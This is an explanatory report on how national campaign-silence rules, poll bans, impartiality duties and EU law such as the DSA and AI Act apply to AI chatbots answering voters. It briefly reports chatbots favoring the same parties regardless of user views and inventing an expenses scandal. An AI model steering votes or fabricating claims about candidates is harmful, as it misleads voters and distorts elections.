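# Adapting AI assistants to national election rules on campaign silence, opinion polls and political neutrality

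## Election-period speech rules and why chatbots now meet them

Many countries restrict political speech in the days around a vote by pausing campaigning, banning the publication of new opinion polls, or requiring broadcasters to treat the competing parties fairly. Legislators wrote most of these rules for parties, newspapers and television stations, before voters could ask an AI assistant questions. An AI assistant here means a general-purpose chatbot that a company offers to the public, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Grok. The company, or provider, tends to offer much the same product worldwide, but election law differs from country to country.

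Suppose three people ask the same assistant "who is the best candidate?" on the same Saturday. The first lives in Poland, which votes the next day. Polish law has forbidden campaigning since midnight, including urging people to vote for a particular candidate. The second lives in Brazil, which also votes the next day. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) recounts that Brazil's electoral court banned chatbot vote recommendations (answers that tell a user, directly or indirectly, whom to vote for) in March 2026. The third is an American with a mail ballot. The US Supreme Court upheld a ban on campaigning near polling places in *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), but a general ban on election-day persuasion would almost certainly fail in court. An answer that names a candidate is therefore ordinary speech in the United States but breaks the rules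 in Brazil. In Poland, its legality depends on whether a reply from a company's software to one person who asked counts as campaigning.

### Three families of rules

A silence period is a fixed time before or during voting when the law forbids some or all campaigning. Its length and strictness vary by country. Indonesia bans campaigning for the three days before the vote, while Japan bans it only on election day. Australia bans only political advertising on television and radio, from midnight on the Wednesday before a Saturday vote.

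The usual argument for silence periods is that they give voters time to reflect, free of outside pressure, before they choose. Spain calls its silent day the "reflection day", and Singapore calls its own a "cooling-off period". Defenders add that an accusation made on the last evening can do damage before anyone has time to answer it. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because a silence period also prevents replies to anything a rival said just before it began.

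A polling ban forbids publishing opinion polls, exit polls (surveys of people leaving the polling station) or early results for a fixed period. Spain's ban covers the last five days before the vote, Taiwan's the last ten and Italy's the last fifteen, while the United Kingdom bans only exit polls, and only until voting ends. The concern about last-minute claims that can't be answered in time is stronger for polls, because a poll looks like a measurement and other pollsters have no time to check a faulty or invented one published the night before the vote.

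Bans on early results are based on equality between voters. Canada used to forbid spreading results from its Atlantic provinces while polling stations in the west were still open, so that western voters would not know the eastern results when they voted. Its Supreme Court upheld that rule in 2007, but the government later decided it made no sense in an age of social media, and Parliament repealed it in 2014. Judges have often been harder on opinion-poll bans than on silence periods. In 2007, Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down the country's opinion-poll ban but kept its silence period.

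An impartiality duty is a broadcaster's legal obligation to treat parties, candidates or controversial matters fairly. It is justified partly by equality between competitors, since a party should not get a better hearing just because it has richer supporters, and partly by the reach of broadcasting. A television channel reaches many homes at once, and for decades there were few channels to choose from. The duty therefore depends on the medium. While British polling stations are open, broadcasters may not report on the campaign, but parties can keep campaigning and newspapers and websites face no extra restriction. The same sentence can be lawful on a newspaper's website and unlawful on the evening news, and an AI assistant is neither a newspaper nor a broadcaster.

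### What a provider can change in a day

A provider that wants its assistant to behave differently in Poland this weekend has four parts of the system to work on, some much faster to change than others.

A chatbot is built around a trained model, a very large set of numbers that the provider has fitted to an enormous body of text so that the model can compute which words are likely to come next. Training stops at some date, and the model contains no information about candidates who came forward later. Its information about parties and politicians, along with any political leanings, is spread across those numbers, so an engineer cannot correct what it contains about Poland by editing a single entry. To change the model, the provider has to train it further and then test whether something else got worse. This takes weeks or more, and the resulting model normally serves every country at once.

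The standing instructions, or system prompt, are text that the provider places before every conversation. They can include the date, the tone to use, and how to respond when someone asks for a vote recommendation. A provider can rewrite them in minutes, and its software can add a paragraph only for users in one country during set hours. Models usually follow these instructions, but a long conversation or odd phrasing can cause them not to.

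Filters are separate programs that check the user's question or the drafted answer and then block it, replace it or send the user elsewhere. Switching on an existing filter for one country takes a day. Building a new one to catch disguised recommendations in Polish, including those that use nicknames for politicians or campaign slang, takes longer because it requires examples and testing in that language.

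The remaining part is web search. Many assistants fetch pages when a user asks a question and compose the answer from them. The provider can turn search off for a topic, favor the site of the electoral authority (the court, commission or regulator that enforces a country's election rules), or show only links. It can't control what the pages contain, and they may well include a forbidden poll on a foreign site.

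States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), a study of how ChatGPT and Google's AI answer American voters' questions, recorded one such change by chance. While the organization was collecting responses, Google's written summaries began to disappear around 2 February 2026. Earlier responses had averaged 224.5 words, but many now consisted of a nine-word notice above a list of links. Spot checks on other subjects still produced summaries on the same days, which suggests that the change affected election questions more. The summaries returned from 10 to 12 February and again on the 19th before disappearing once more.

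Google seems to have applied that switch by topic, not by country, but a provider could technically limit it to a particular place and date. Before the change, 55.6% of the summaries mentioned the state's official election site. Afterwards none did, although the average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6. Google's reasons remain unclear. States United asked the assistant, and its answer included accuracy and revenue, but an assistant's account of its maker's motives is poor evidence.

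A provider that learns on Friday of a silence period starting at midnight can still adjust the instructions, existing filters and search settings, but the underlying model will have the same leanings on Saturday.

### A broadcast and a private answer

A broadcast sends the same words to everyone at once. Rival parties can hear it and complain, and a regulator can record it and count each party's airtime. Only the person who asked for an assistant's answer sees it, unless they share it.

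There is also no single text to examine. The model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software usually picks among the likely ones partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers a minute apart. The user's wording, the earlier conversation and that day's search results can also change the answer. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), West Virginia voter Adam Johnson reminded ChatGPT that it had once flatly refused to answer his political questions. This time it offered to compare candidates by criteria he chose, but added that it should not tell him how to vote. OpenAI may have changed something in between, his wording may have differed, or the difference may have been due to chance. Neither Johnson nor an electoral authority with a screenshot of one of the two conversations could know which.

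The reasons for the old rules do not all apply equally to chatbot answers. Such answers perhaps interfere least with the aim of giving voters time to reflect, because a voter who asks for a comparison of two candidates on the eve of the vote may be doing the very reflecting the law is meant to protect. Still, researcher Rafael Batista told NPR that a chatbot may select whatever reinforces a voter's existing leaning, leaving the voter more confident but not much better informed.

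False claims are a greater worry in private conversations, because a candidate cannot rebut a falsehood that only one voter has read. The British think tank Demos tested five AI services on a single day before the 2026 Scottish election and found factual errors in 34.1% of the responses, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on "unreliable" AI services* (2026). The errors included an invented expenses scandal, which is the kind of late claim that silence periods exist to prevent. Accuracy depends heavily on the service and the question, however. States United found no factual errors in its 402 responses from early 2026, most of which concerned the mechanics of voting and who was standing.

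Equality and reach are harder to judge. A single answer has little reach, but one model writes all of them, so any political lean in the model recurs across conversations. The Dutch data protection authority tested several chatbots as voting aids in October 2025. According to AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025), one of the same two parties came out on top in more than 56% of cases, whatever views the test user had expressed, and for one chatbot the share was above 80%. Experiments have also shown that chatbots instructed to argue for a party can change some people's voting plans. An assistant can therefore approach the reach of a broadcaster, even though each user receives different answers.

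### How many voters ask

How much this matters depends on how many voters use assistants, and for what. Published figures range from under 5% to over 40%, mostly because pollsters ask about very different things, such as looking up a fact, intending to ask about candidates, or letting an assistant help with the choice.

The most direct evidence on whether people use chatbots to decide how to vote comes from Britain. In *How AI is shaping elections*, Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen (2026) found that 4.5% of UK adults had used AI to help them decide whom to vote for, and that 14.1% were open to doing so. They also found that 20.3% used chatbots for political information of any kind. These figures may be somewhat high, because 93.1% of the sample had used a chatbot before, which suggests that the panel was more familiar with the technology than the general public. In Scotland, Luxton, Frelin and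 colleagues (2026) found in *From chatbots to the ballotbox* that 7% of respondents had used a chatbot to help decide their vote, as had 13% of those aged 16 to 24. But 71% had never used one for anything to do with the election.

Voters' use of chatbots has probably grown since the 2024 general election, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that 13% of eligible voters had consulted one for information relevant to their vote. Demos found 20% in a poll before the local and devolved elections of May 2026, published as Opinium's *AI, elections and online misinformation* (2026). Its question also counted AI search services, so the difference between the two figures is not a precise measure of growth.

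Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, one in ten people surveyed by AlgoSoc, a consortium of Dutch universities, said they were likely to ask an AI tool for advice on candidates, parties or election issues. The share was 17.2% among those under 35 and 5.9% among those aged 55 or over. Commentators often repeat the one-in-ten figure, which measures intended use. AlgoSoc's extrapolation to 1.8 million citizens is too high because it takes a tenth of the whole population, including children.

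American pollsters have asked mainly about information, intention and comfort. The largest number in circulation is 42%, from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). It is the share of all US adults who use chatbots to search for information on any subject, though NPR reported it as a share of chatbot users. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) is closer to politics. In that survey, 11% said they get information about the government from a chatbot at least once a day, and the share who never do fell from 69% in 2024 to 51%.

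In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 63% of Americans surveyed said they were not comfortable using AI to choose a candidate. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, from the newsletter caucusai (2026), reported that 15% of registered voters were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, and argued that this group could decide a close race. That claim is open to some doubt, because the share was only 9% among voters undecided between the parties. However, 62% expected to use Google Search, where an AI summary may appear above the results whether or not the voter wants one.

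People who do ask chatbots about voting often have a practical reason. Mia Taylor faced dozens of local contests on her Los Angeles County ballot, so she photographed it and turned to Claude (The Inquirer, *Who should I vote for?*, 2026). Several voters told NPR that they relied on chatbots for minor races that the press hardly covers.

| Who asked | Whom and when | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | 2,499 UK adults, 2024 general election | 13% of eligible voters used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote |
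| Yousefi and colleagues | 2,137 UK adults, 2026 | 4.5% used AI to help decide a vote |
| Opinium, for Demos | 2,005 UK adults, 30 April to 6 May 2026 | 20% used a chatbot or AI search for election information |
| Luxton and colleagues, with Survation | People in Scotland aged 16 and over, week before the May 2026 election | 7% used a chatbot to help decide a vote |
| AlgoSoc | 1,220 Dutch citizens, before the October 2025 election | 10% likely to ask AI for election advice |
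| Pew Research Center | US adults, 17 to 23 February 2026 | 42% search for information with chatbots |
| Verasight | 1,000 US adults, 6 to 16 March 2026 | 56% never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics |
| caucusai, with Change Research | 1,892 people, weighted to registered voters, 5 to 10 May 2026 | 15% likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates |
| AP-NORC | 1,036 US adults, 29 July to 10 August 2026 | 11% get information about government from a chatbot daily |

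These figures don't show which day voters asked their questions, which matters for silence periods and polling bans. The closest evidence comes from an older tool, the online voting guide, which matches a user's views to party positions. Many Dutch voters use these guides only in the last days before an election, and AlgoSoc expects the same of chatbots. If that is right, voters will ask chatbots the most questions when the law is strictest.

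## Deciding whether a national rule covers an assistant

If voters do save most of their questions for the last days of a campaign, a provider needs to know beforehand which election rules apply to the answers. Very few rules mention AI, so a lawyer usually has to decide whether older wording fits a chatbot. Five questions do most of the work:

1. Whom does the rule bind? It may bind candidates and parties, broadcasters, anyone at all, or AI providers by name.
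2. Which act does it forbid? A reply can discuss an election without advertising a candidate or urging anyone to vote.
3. Does the act have to be public?
4. Which media does the rule name, if any?
5. Does the rule reach a company based abroad?

A rule normally covers an assistant only if the answer to every question supports coverage, so the check can end at the first clear "no". That "no" often comes from the rule's list of media. *Political advertising and media campaign during the pre-election period* (Glavaš, 2017), a comparative study for the OSCE's mission in Montenegro, found that print and radio usually face looser rules on political advertising than television does. It also named election silence among the standards that needed redefining because of social media, but did not examine that problem.

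### One answer under four laws

Suppose a voter asks an assistant on polling day to compare two candidates on housing and tax. The assistant sets out each candidate's position, with links, and ends by saying that the first candidate is the closer match, given what the voter has said.

| | United Kingdom | Canada | Poland | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Ofcom Broadcasting Code, rule 6.4 | Canada Elections Act, section 323 | Election Code, articles 105 and 498 | Electoral court's rules of March 2026 |
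| Whom it binds | Ofcom's licensees and the BBC | Any person | Anyone | AI providers |
| Forbidden act | "Discussion and analysis" of election issues | Transmitting "election advertising" | "Inducing or encouraging" people to vote a certain way | Recommending a vote |
| Must it be public? | Yes, as a broadcast | Yes | Yes | No |
| Media | Television and radio | Any | Any | AI systems |
| Foreign company | Only as a licensee | Unclear | Doubtful | Yes |

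The British rule prohibits the most content but applies to the fewest kinds of media. Under rule 6.4, "Discussion and analysis of election and referendum issues must finish when the poll ..." That clearly covers a comparison of two candidates. But Ofcom, the media regulator, applies its code only to broadcasters, so the assistant's whole answer is lawful, including the closing sentence.

Section 323 of Canada's statute applies to every "person", which includes companies. Nobody may "transmit election advertising to the public in an electoral district on polling day" until the polling stations there close. Election advertising can travel "by any means", so a chatbot is not exempt as a medium. It is harder to decide whether a reply counts as election advertising, because the statute requires an "advertising message" that promotes or opposes a party or candidate. The closing sentence promotes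 one, but nobody placed it as an advertisement. Elections Canada's guidance treats an internet message as advertising only if it has, or would normally have, a placement cost, and an ordinary reply has none. That interpretation gives the provider good protection, but a court could reject it. The statute's own exemption for unpaid political views online covers only individuals.

Polish law covers unpaid campaigning. Article 105 of the Election Code defines campaigning as publicly "inducing or encouraging" people to vote in a particular way, and under article 498 anyone who does so during the silence period faces a fine. The comparison alone does not meet that definition. The closing sentence arguably does, although a provider could reply that it only describes a fit between two sets of opinions. It is harder to say whether a reply to one user is "public". Prosecution would also be difficult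 in practice, because Poland punishes this as a petty offence, and its petty-offence law is aimed at people, not companies, and mainly at acts committed in Poland. A prosecutor would have to find a person at the provider who did the campaigning.

Brazil's electoral court removed most of these doubts by explicitly covering AI providers and forbidding voting recommendations, in what Erikson calls a blanket ban. A provider cannot defend a recommendation by arguing that it was private, unpaid or given on request. A comparison that ends with a recommendation breaks the rule, but the same comparison without one is much safer. Foreign companies also have reason to expect enforcement, because Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X nationwide in 2024 after the company failed to name a legal representative in the country.

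The comparison is probably lawful in all four countries, but one closing sentence is lawful in Britain, probably lawful in Canada, of uncertain legality in Poland and forbidden in Brazil.

### The Digital Services Act

A provider also has to consider the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, which covers online intermediaries that serve users in the EU, wherever they are based. The DSA places extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them as a "very large online platform" or "very large online search engine". Article 34 requires these services to assess systemic risks, including "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". Article 35 requires them to take reasonable and proportionate measures to reduce those risks, but the DSA does not forbid any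 particular answer.

One assistant, ChatGPT, now has this status. The Commission designated it as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes it as a "hybrid service" because it converses with users and searches the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so the extra duties did not yet apply when Sweden voted in September 2026. Once they apply, a breach could cost up to 6% of annual global turnover, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*.

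Lawyers had argued for some time about whether a chatbot can be a search engine. The DSA's definition covers services that let users search "in principle, all websites", and they disagreed about whether this includes a service that composes an answer instead of returning a list of links. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) urged the Commission to focus on the service's function and classify it as a search engine. Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, considered the classification defensible, but thought its consequences would depend on how the Commission applies it, since ChatGPT works differently from older search engines.

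ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act (DSA) leaves open how much of the service is covered. OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly users in the EU for the search function, but Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that these are only part of ChatGPT's audience. Many conversations don't use web search. The Commission designated Snapchat's social network but not its messaging service, and OpenAI could ask it to exclude chat without search in the same way. However, Article 34 also covers a service's "related systems", which Vermeulen and Lemoine think may include the chat function.

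The argument is a good one for election answers. A ChatGPT reply comparing the two candidates falls within the designated function if ChatGPT searches the web first, but may fall outside it if ChatGPT answers from training alone. Because the same model writes both kinds of answer, it would be hard for OpenAI to assess political lean in the first without learning about the second. In any case, the European Commission has gained powers to investigate related systems "where applicable".

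The August announcement designated no other assistant. A provider can still come under the duty if its chatbot is part of a larger designated service. Google Search, Bing and X were all designated in 2023, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirms in a footnote that AI systems embedded in very large platforms are subject to the DSA's risk rules. Google's AI summaries above search results can therefore fall under the election-risk duty even though its stand-alone assistant does not.

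#### Election guidelines, old and new

In April 2024, the Commission adopted guidelines on what it expects from designated services before a vote. They are recommendations, and a provider may choose other measures if those work. The Decoder reported that the Commission wanted providers to make AI-generated content identifiable, for example through watermarks, and to base it on reliable sources. The recommendation on sources is more useful for an assistant, because a user who has just asked a chatbot a question already knows that a machine wrote the reply.

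On 10 November 2026 the Commission published a draft revision and invited comments until 23 November. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines* (2026) lists five main changes:

- Platforms should detect coordinated foreign manipulation early and dismantle the networks behind it.
- They should test their recommender systems (the software that selects what users see) for manipulation before every national election, and keep a record of changes in the six months before a vote.
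- They should label deepfakes clearly, make the label stay on when users share them, and quickly remove illegal deepfakes of candidates.
- They should give candidates dedicated channels for reporting threats, harassment and impersonation, on equal terms.
- Within 30 days of an election they should report to the Commission and national authorities on how they reduced the risks, and publish a version of that report.

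The items on generative AI concern images, audio and video that people share. None of the five announced changes covers an assistant's reply to a voter who asks whom to vote for. The Commission also describes the guidelines as content-neutral and does not ask anyone to delete lawful content, so the guidelines give a provider no reason to withhold the comparison in the example. Testing before each election and reporting afterwards would be easier to apply to ChatGPT, although it is unclear whether the Commission would treat a chatbot's selection and ordering of candidates as a recommender system.

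It is unclear how much the duty achieves. DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* reviewed recent elections in Romania, Germany and Poland and found the results sobering. The system relies on companies assessing themselves, and outsiders still learned too little to judge whether the measures were sufficient. Outsiders can see even less of what an assistant says, because its answers are private. The designation should help somewhat, because approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks once the extra duties start in January 2027, as Vermeulen and Lemoine note.

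#### Where EU law meets a national silence period

The DSA's risk duties also cover illegal content, which the act defines to include information that breaches a member state's law. If a Polish court ruled that the closing sentence was unlawful campaigning, OpenAI would have to treat such answers as an illegal-content risk as well as an election risk.

EU law also limits what Poland can demand. Under the e-commerce directive of 2000, an online service is regulated mainly by the country where it is established, which for ChatGPT is Ireland. In *Google Ireland v KommAustria* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that Austria could not impose general obligations on a whole category of online platforms established in other member states. A country may still act against a particular service for reasons such as public policy, if it follows a set procedure. A provider could cite the ruling to challenge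 a national silence period, but the challenge might fail because the silence period binds everyone in the country, not just platforms. The court has not yet considered election silence.

### Can an unpaid answer be political advertising?

The EU's other election-specific law is Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It requires labels and transparency notices on political advertisements and restricts their targeting. According to Osborne Clarke (2025), the rules apply whenever someone disseminates a political advertisement in the EU, wherever the sponsor or provider is established.

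A message must meet both parts of the definition. First, as Mondaq's *New EU rules on transparency and targeting of political advertising* quotes it, the message must be "normally provided for remuneration or through in-house activities" or belong to a political advertising campaign. Second, it must come from or on behalf of a political actor, or be "liable and designed to influence voting behaviour". PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* quotes that last phrase from the legislators' provisional deal.

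An ordinary comparison meets neither condition. No candidate pays for it, and a user's monthly subscription buys the use of the assistant, not the delivery of a political message. The regulation's preamble counts benefits in kind as remuneration, but a provider receives none from a candidate whom its model happens to describe favorably. The answer also isn't "designed" to influence a vote merely because it may do so. The closing sentence comes closer to being covered because it is plainly liable to influence the user, but it still has no sponsor.

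The words "in-house activities" limit this defense, because they are meant to cover organizations that produce and spread their own political messages without hiring anyone. A provider that wrote standing instructions telling its assistant to favor one party would be doing something very similar, and could no longer use the lack of payment as a defense. A model that favors a party because of its training data is different, because nobody designed it to do so. Proving which had happened would require access to the provider's instructions and training records.

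The regulation would clearly cover a candidate's paid advertisement inside an assistant's answer. Shortly before the designation, OpenAI announced that companies would be able to advertise in ChatGPT across Europe. Large platforms have mostly responded to the regulation by refusing all political advertising in the EU. The European Commission issued guidance in October 2025, and its *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026) brought companies and other interested groups together on 4 November 2026 to review early experience and improve legal clarity.

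The closing sentence may matter more under the EU's AI Act, a product-safety law that sorts AI systems by risk. The Act treats a system as high-risk if it is "intended to be used for influencing" an election or people's voting behavior and people see its output directly. A high-risk system is lawful but has to meet safety requirements before it goes on the market. One voter seeing the output is enough, so it doesn't matter whether an answer counts as public or private. The voter doesn't have to change their mind either.

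The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 include in this class tools that use a voter's views to find the "closest match" among parties. They exclude general-purpose chatbots with sufficient safeguards, such as one that declines to give voting advice or one that offers only neutral facts about elections, parties and candidates. The comparison fits the second example fairly well without its last sentence, but including that sentence makes it do what the matching tools do.

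The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* infers that a general chatbot without such safeguards can count as a voting-advice tool, and asks the Commission to say so openly. This is plausible but not certain, because the AI Act goes by the provider's intended purpose, and a provider can say it never meant its assistant for voting advice. The Commission expects to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, and the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems apply only from December 2027.

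### Private answers as publication

In Canada and Poland, whether the rules cover an assistant depends largely on whether it speaks "to the public" when it replies to one person. One argument that it does is that the service is open to everyone. A newspaper's website also sends its pages to one reader at a time, on request, and nobody doubts that it publishes. Some legislators have defined publication broadly enough to include an assistant's replies. The British ban on exit polls, in section 66A of the Representation of the People Act 1983, covers making information available to "any section of the public, in whatever form and by whatever means". If a model favors the same party across many conversations, as happened in the Dutch tests, the combined effect also resembles that of a published endorsement.

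The opposing argument is that a newspaper's page exists before anyone asks for it and is the same for every reader, while an assistant writes its reply for one user, who asked for it and may be the only person ever to see it. That resembles asking a well-informed friend, and because the Polish code says "publicly", it does not cover conversations between friends. Courts also tend to interpret narrowly any provision that carries a fine. Brazil's separate rule for AI providers slightly supports this argument, since it suggests that the older wording left room for doubt, though a court may also write a new rule simply to clarify an existing duty.

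The first side can draw only a weak analogy with defamation law, where a false statement to a single third person counts as publication. One listener can be enough to damage someone's reputation, but election silence protects a contest among thousands or millions of voters, which one reply hardly affects.

The stronger argument seems to be that a single spontaneous reply is not publication. That argument weakens as the provider decides more of the content in advance. A standing instruction that favors a candidate gives many people the same message, even if the wording differs. A written summary that appears above the search results for anyone who types a candidate's name is also close to ordinary publishing. When a user posts a reply publicly on social media, the user is the publisher.

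No court appears to have decided whether an assistant's private reply is public campaigning under the Polish code or a transmission to the public under Canadian election law. Nor does any court appear to have decided whether Regulation 2024/900 covers unpaid replies. The closest question to reach a high court is about copyright. In 2025 a Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether Google's chatbot communicates a press publisher's text to the public when a reply reproduces part of it. Judges read the word "public" in light of each statute's purpose, so a ruling on publishers' rights could guide an electoral court but would not bind it.

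## Applying campaign silence periods

Political advice that is lawful at 11 p.m. can carry a fine an hour later if a silence period starts at midnight. Published lists usually sort these periods by length, but whom the rule binds and which acts it forbids matter more for an assistant. A one-day ban on urging people to vote a certain way may restrict a chatbot's answers, while a much longer ban on rallies does not.

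### Who has to stay silent, and for how long

The United States restricts campaigning only near polling places. Hungary now does much the same, although many lists still show it as having a silent day. In its review of a new law on election procedure, the Constitutional Court of Hungary (2013) noted that the legislature had abolished the general campaign silence and kept only voting-day limits, including a ban on campaigning within 150 meters of polling stations.

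British and Australian silence rules bind only broadcasters, and Canada's rule covers only advertising. Italy's 1956 law bans everyone from holding rallies or putting up new posters, and a later decree extended the silence to private radio and television. The rules in Spain, Poland, France, Singapore, India and Mexico are broader, and most cover campaign messages of any kind.

The table follows the statutes and the electoral authorities' guidance on them.

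| Country | Starts | Ends | Who must comply | What the law forbids | Internet | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Tennessee) | Opening of polls | Close of polls | Anyone within 100 feet of a polling place | Soliciting votes, showing campaign material | Not covered | Up to 30 days in jail or a $50 fine |
| Hungary | Voting day | Close of polls | Anyone, except citizens talking privately | Campaigning in public areas within 150 meters of a polling station | Not covered | Fine |
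| United Kingdom | 7 a.m. on voting day | 10 p.m. | Broadcasters | Discussing and analyzing election issues | Not covered | Ofcom sanctions, including fines |
| Canada | Start of voting day | Local close of polls | Any person or group | Transmitting election advertising | Covered, except unchanged earlier messages | Up to C$5,000 for a company, or prosecution |
| Australia | End of the Wednesday before a Saturday vote | Close of polls | Broadcasters | Political advertising on television and radio | Not covered | Action by the broadcasting regulator |
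| Italy | Start of the day before | Close of polls | Anyone | Rallies, election meetings, new posters | Not mentioned | €103 to €1,032 |
| France | Start of the day before | Close of polls | Anyone | Leaflets, meetings, mass phone calls, electronic campaign messages | Covered | €3,750 |
| Poland | Start of the day before | Close of polls | Anyone | Publicly urging a vote, rallies, spreading campaign material | Covered, according to the electoral commission | Up to 5,000 złoty |
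| Spain | Start of the day before | Close of polls | Anyone | Campaign acts and election propaganda | Covered | Three months to a year in prison, or a fine |
| Singapore | Start of the day before | Close of polls | Any person | Campaigning and publishing election advertising | Covered, except personal views | Up to S$1,000, 12 months in prison, or both |
| India | 48 hours before polls close | Close of polls in that area | Any person | Public meetings, showing "election matter" on screens | Disputed | Up to two years in prison, a fine, or both |
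| Mexico | Start of the third day before | Close of polls | Parties, candidates and their supporters | Campaign events, propaganda, canvassing | Covered, according to the electoral tribunal | Fines; a party can also lose airtime |

Campaign silence periods range from 15 hours in Britain to nearly four days in Mexico. Italy's is longer when voting takes place over two days. India's lasts 48 hours in each polling area, but the 2024 general election had seven phases between 19 April and 1 June, so a rally could be illegal in one state while legal in another.

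Legislators drafted several of these texts with physical campaigning in mind. Hungary's former silence rule, quoted in the National Election Committee's *14/2006. (IV. 18.) OVB resolution on campaign silence* (2006), listed free rides to the polls, food and drink, and party badges among the breaches. India's statute forbids showing election matter to the public by "cinematograph, television or other similar apparatus", which does not clearly cover a phone that displays an answer to its owner. India's Election Commission has partly avoided this problem through a voluntary 2019 code, in which large platforms agreed to act within three hours on the Commission's notices about silence violations.

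The French text leaves less room for argument because it forbids spreading electoral propaganda by any means of electronic communication to the public. A chatbot is plainly electronic, so a provider could only argue that its answer was not propaganda or did not go to the public. If the provider lost, the maximum fine would be five times the sum in the table, because French criminal law multiplies fines for companies.

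France, Poland, Canada and Singapore all allow online campaign material to stay up during the silence period if it was posted beforehand and has not changed since. A party can therefore leave its manifesto on its website. An assistant can't easily rely on this exception because it composes each answer when the user asks, and a new text repeating the manifesto's slogans may count as a new message. This matters only for answers that would be campaign material in the first place, and for those, linking to the old page is safer than paraphrasing it.

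A silence period adds little for some providers, because national law already bars them from campaigning before it begins. Spain bars companies from campaigning from the day the election is called, subject to the constitutional right to free expression. A company's advice to vote for one party is therefore almost as legally doubtful three weeks before a Spanish election as on reflection day. Singapore bars foreigners from publishing online election advertising throughout the election period, and in April 2025 its authorities ordered Meta to block several posts by foreigners. An English text of Slovenia's *Elections and Referendum Campaign Act (ZVRK)* forbids foreign companies and individuals to organize a campaign. This ban is narrower, because answering a voter's question hardly amounts to organizing a campaign.

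Authorities can enforce campaign silence online, at least against a party they can fine. In 2021, Mexico's electoral institute fined the Green party about 41 million pesos and took away its broadcast spots for a year because influencers had promoted the party on social media during the silence period. The institute mainly targeted the party that benefited rather than the platform that carried the posts.

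### Eight requests on Singapore's Cooling-off Day

Singapore has one of the strictest rules that explicitly cover the internet. Nobody may knowingly publish election advertising on polling day or on Cooling-off Day, the day before. Election advertising is any material that people could reasonably regard as intended to help or harm the chances of a party or candidate, even if it also has another purpose and mentions no names. Publishing means making the material available to the public or a section of it.

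The rule exempts election news in newspapers and on licensed radio and television, as well as individuals who send their own political views to other individuals without a commercial purpose. Parliament wrote neither exception for a company's software. No court appears to have applied the rule to a chatbot, so the table below is an interpretation of the rule's text.

| Request on the silent day | What the text implies | Who could be in breach |
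|---|---|---|
| Where do I vote, and until when? | Permitted | Nobody |
| Summarize this party's manifesto | Probably permitted if neutral, unclear if it reads like the party's own publicity | Provider |
| Compare the two candidates | Probably permitted if even-handed | Provider |
| Whom should I vote for? | A named choice fits the definition of advertising; unclear whether one reply is publication | Provider |
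| Write me a campaign slogan | Writing it is permitted, publishing it that day is forbidden | User |
| Write a post I can publish today | Publishing it is forbidden unless the personal-views exception applies | User, and possibly the provider for helping |
| Translate this party leaflet | Permitted for the user's own reading, forbidden to distribute | User |
| Summarize today's election news | Probably permitted if neutral | Provider |

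The manifesto summary is harder than it looks, because a manifesto is all campaign material and any summary has to repeat some of its promises. But the definition depends on apparent intention, and a plain summary that attributes each promise to the party appears intended to inform. A summary in the party's own enthusiastic voice looks like advertising, and its informative purpose would not exempt it, because the definition allows for material with two purposes. The comparison is safer because treating both candidates equally suggests no wish to help either.

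A request for a vote recommendation is the most likely to put the provider in breach. The user does nothing unlawful by asking or reading the answer. The provider could argue, as in Poland, that a reply to one person is not public. It could not rely on the personal-views exception, because that protects an individual's own opinions.

If publishing the slogan, the post or the leaflet breaches the rule, the user commits the breach. The provider's position depends on what it knows, because Singapore's rule also covers people who knowingly cause or permit publication, and the country's general criminal law punishes people who intentionally help someone commit an offence. Someone who asks for a slogan may want it for a class exercise or the next election, but someone who asks for a post to publish today has stated the purpose. It is unclear whether a company "knows" what its software has processed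 when no employee has read the conversation. A written warning from the Elections Department would make knowledge much easier to prove.

An assistant also can't tell from the wording of a post whether the personal-views exception applies. After a by-election in 2016, the Elections Department reported two activists to the police over Facebook posts from the silent period. It argued that the posts were not private opinions because the activists regularly promoted political views. The same posts might have been lawful from someone with no political following. The police seized the activists' devices, and the cases ended with warnings.

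The eight requests would fare differently under other countries' laws. Poland forbids public encouragement to vote a certain way, so a summary of a manifesto is safer there than in Singapore. Italy's 1956 law would permit on-screen answers to all eight requests, but the user would break it by printing the slogan on a new poster and putting it up.

### What courts have decided

European courts have generally accepted short campaign silence periods, often in rulings that struck down other restrictions. In 2007, Hungary's judges found an eight-day ban on opinion polls disproportionate. They accepted campaign silence only in passing, relying on their 2002 decision that a pause in campaigning helps voters make up their minds freely.

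The Hungarian court's later ruling is more useful to a provider. By 2013 the legislature had dropped general campaign silence but wanted to keep political advertisements off commercial television and radio, and to ban them on public channels in the last 48 hours. The Constitutional Court of Hungary struck down both rules, but said a 48-hour ban on broadcast advertisements was not disproportionate in itself, because broadcasters have exceptional influence. It also rejected a ban on political advertisements in cinemas, where it found no such reason.

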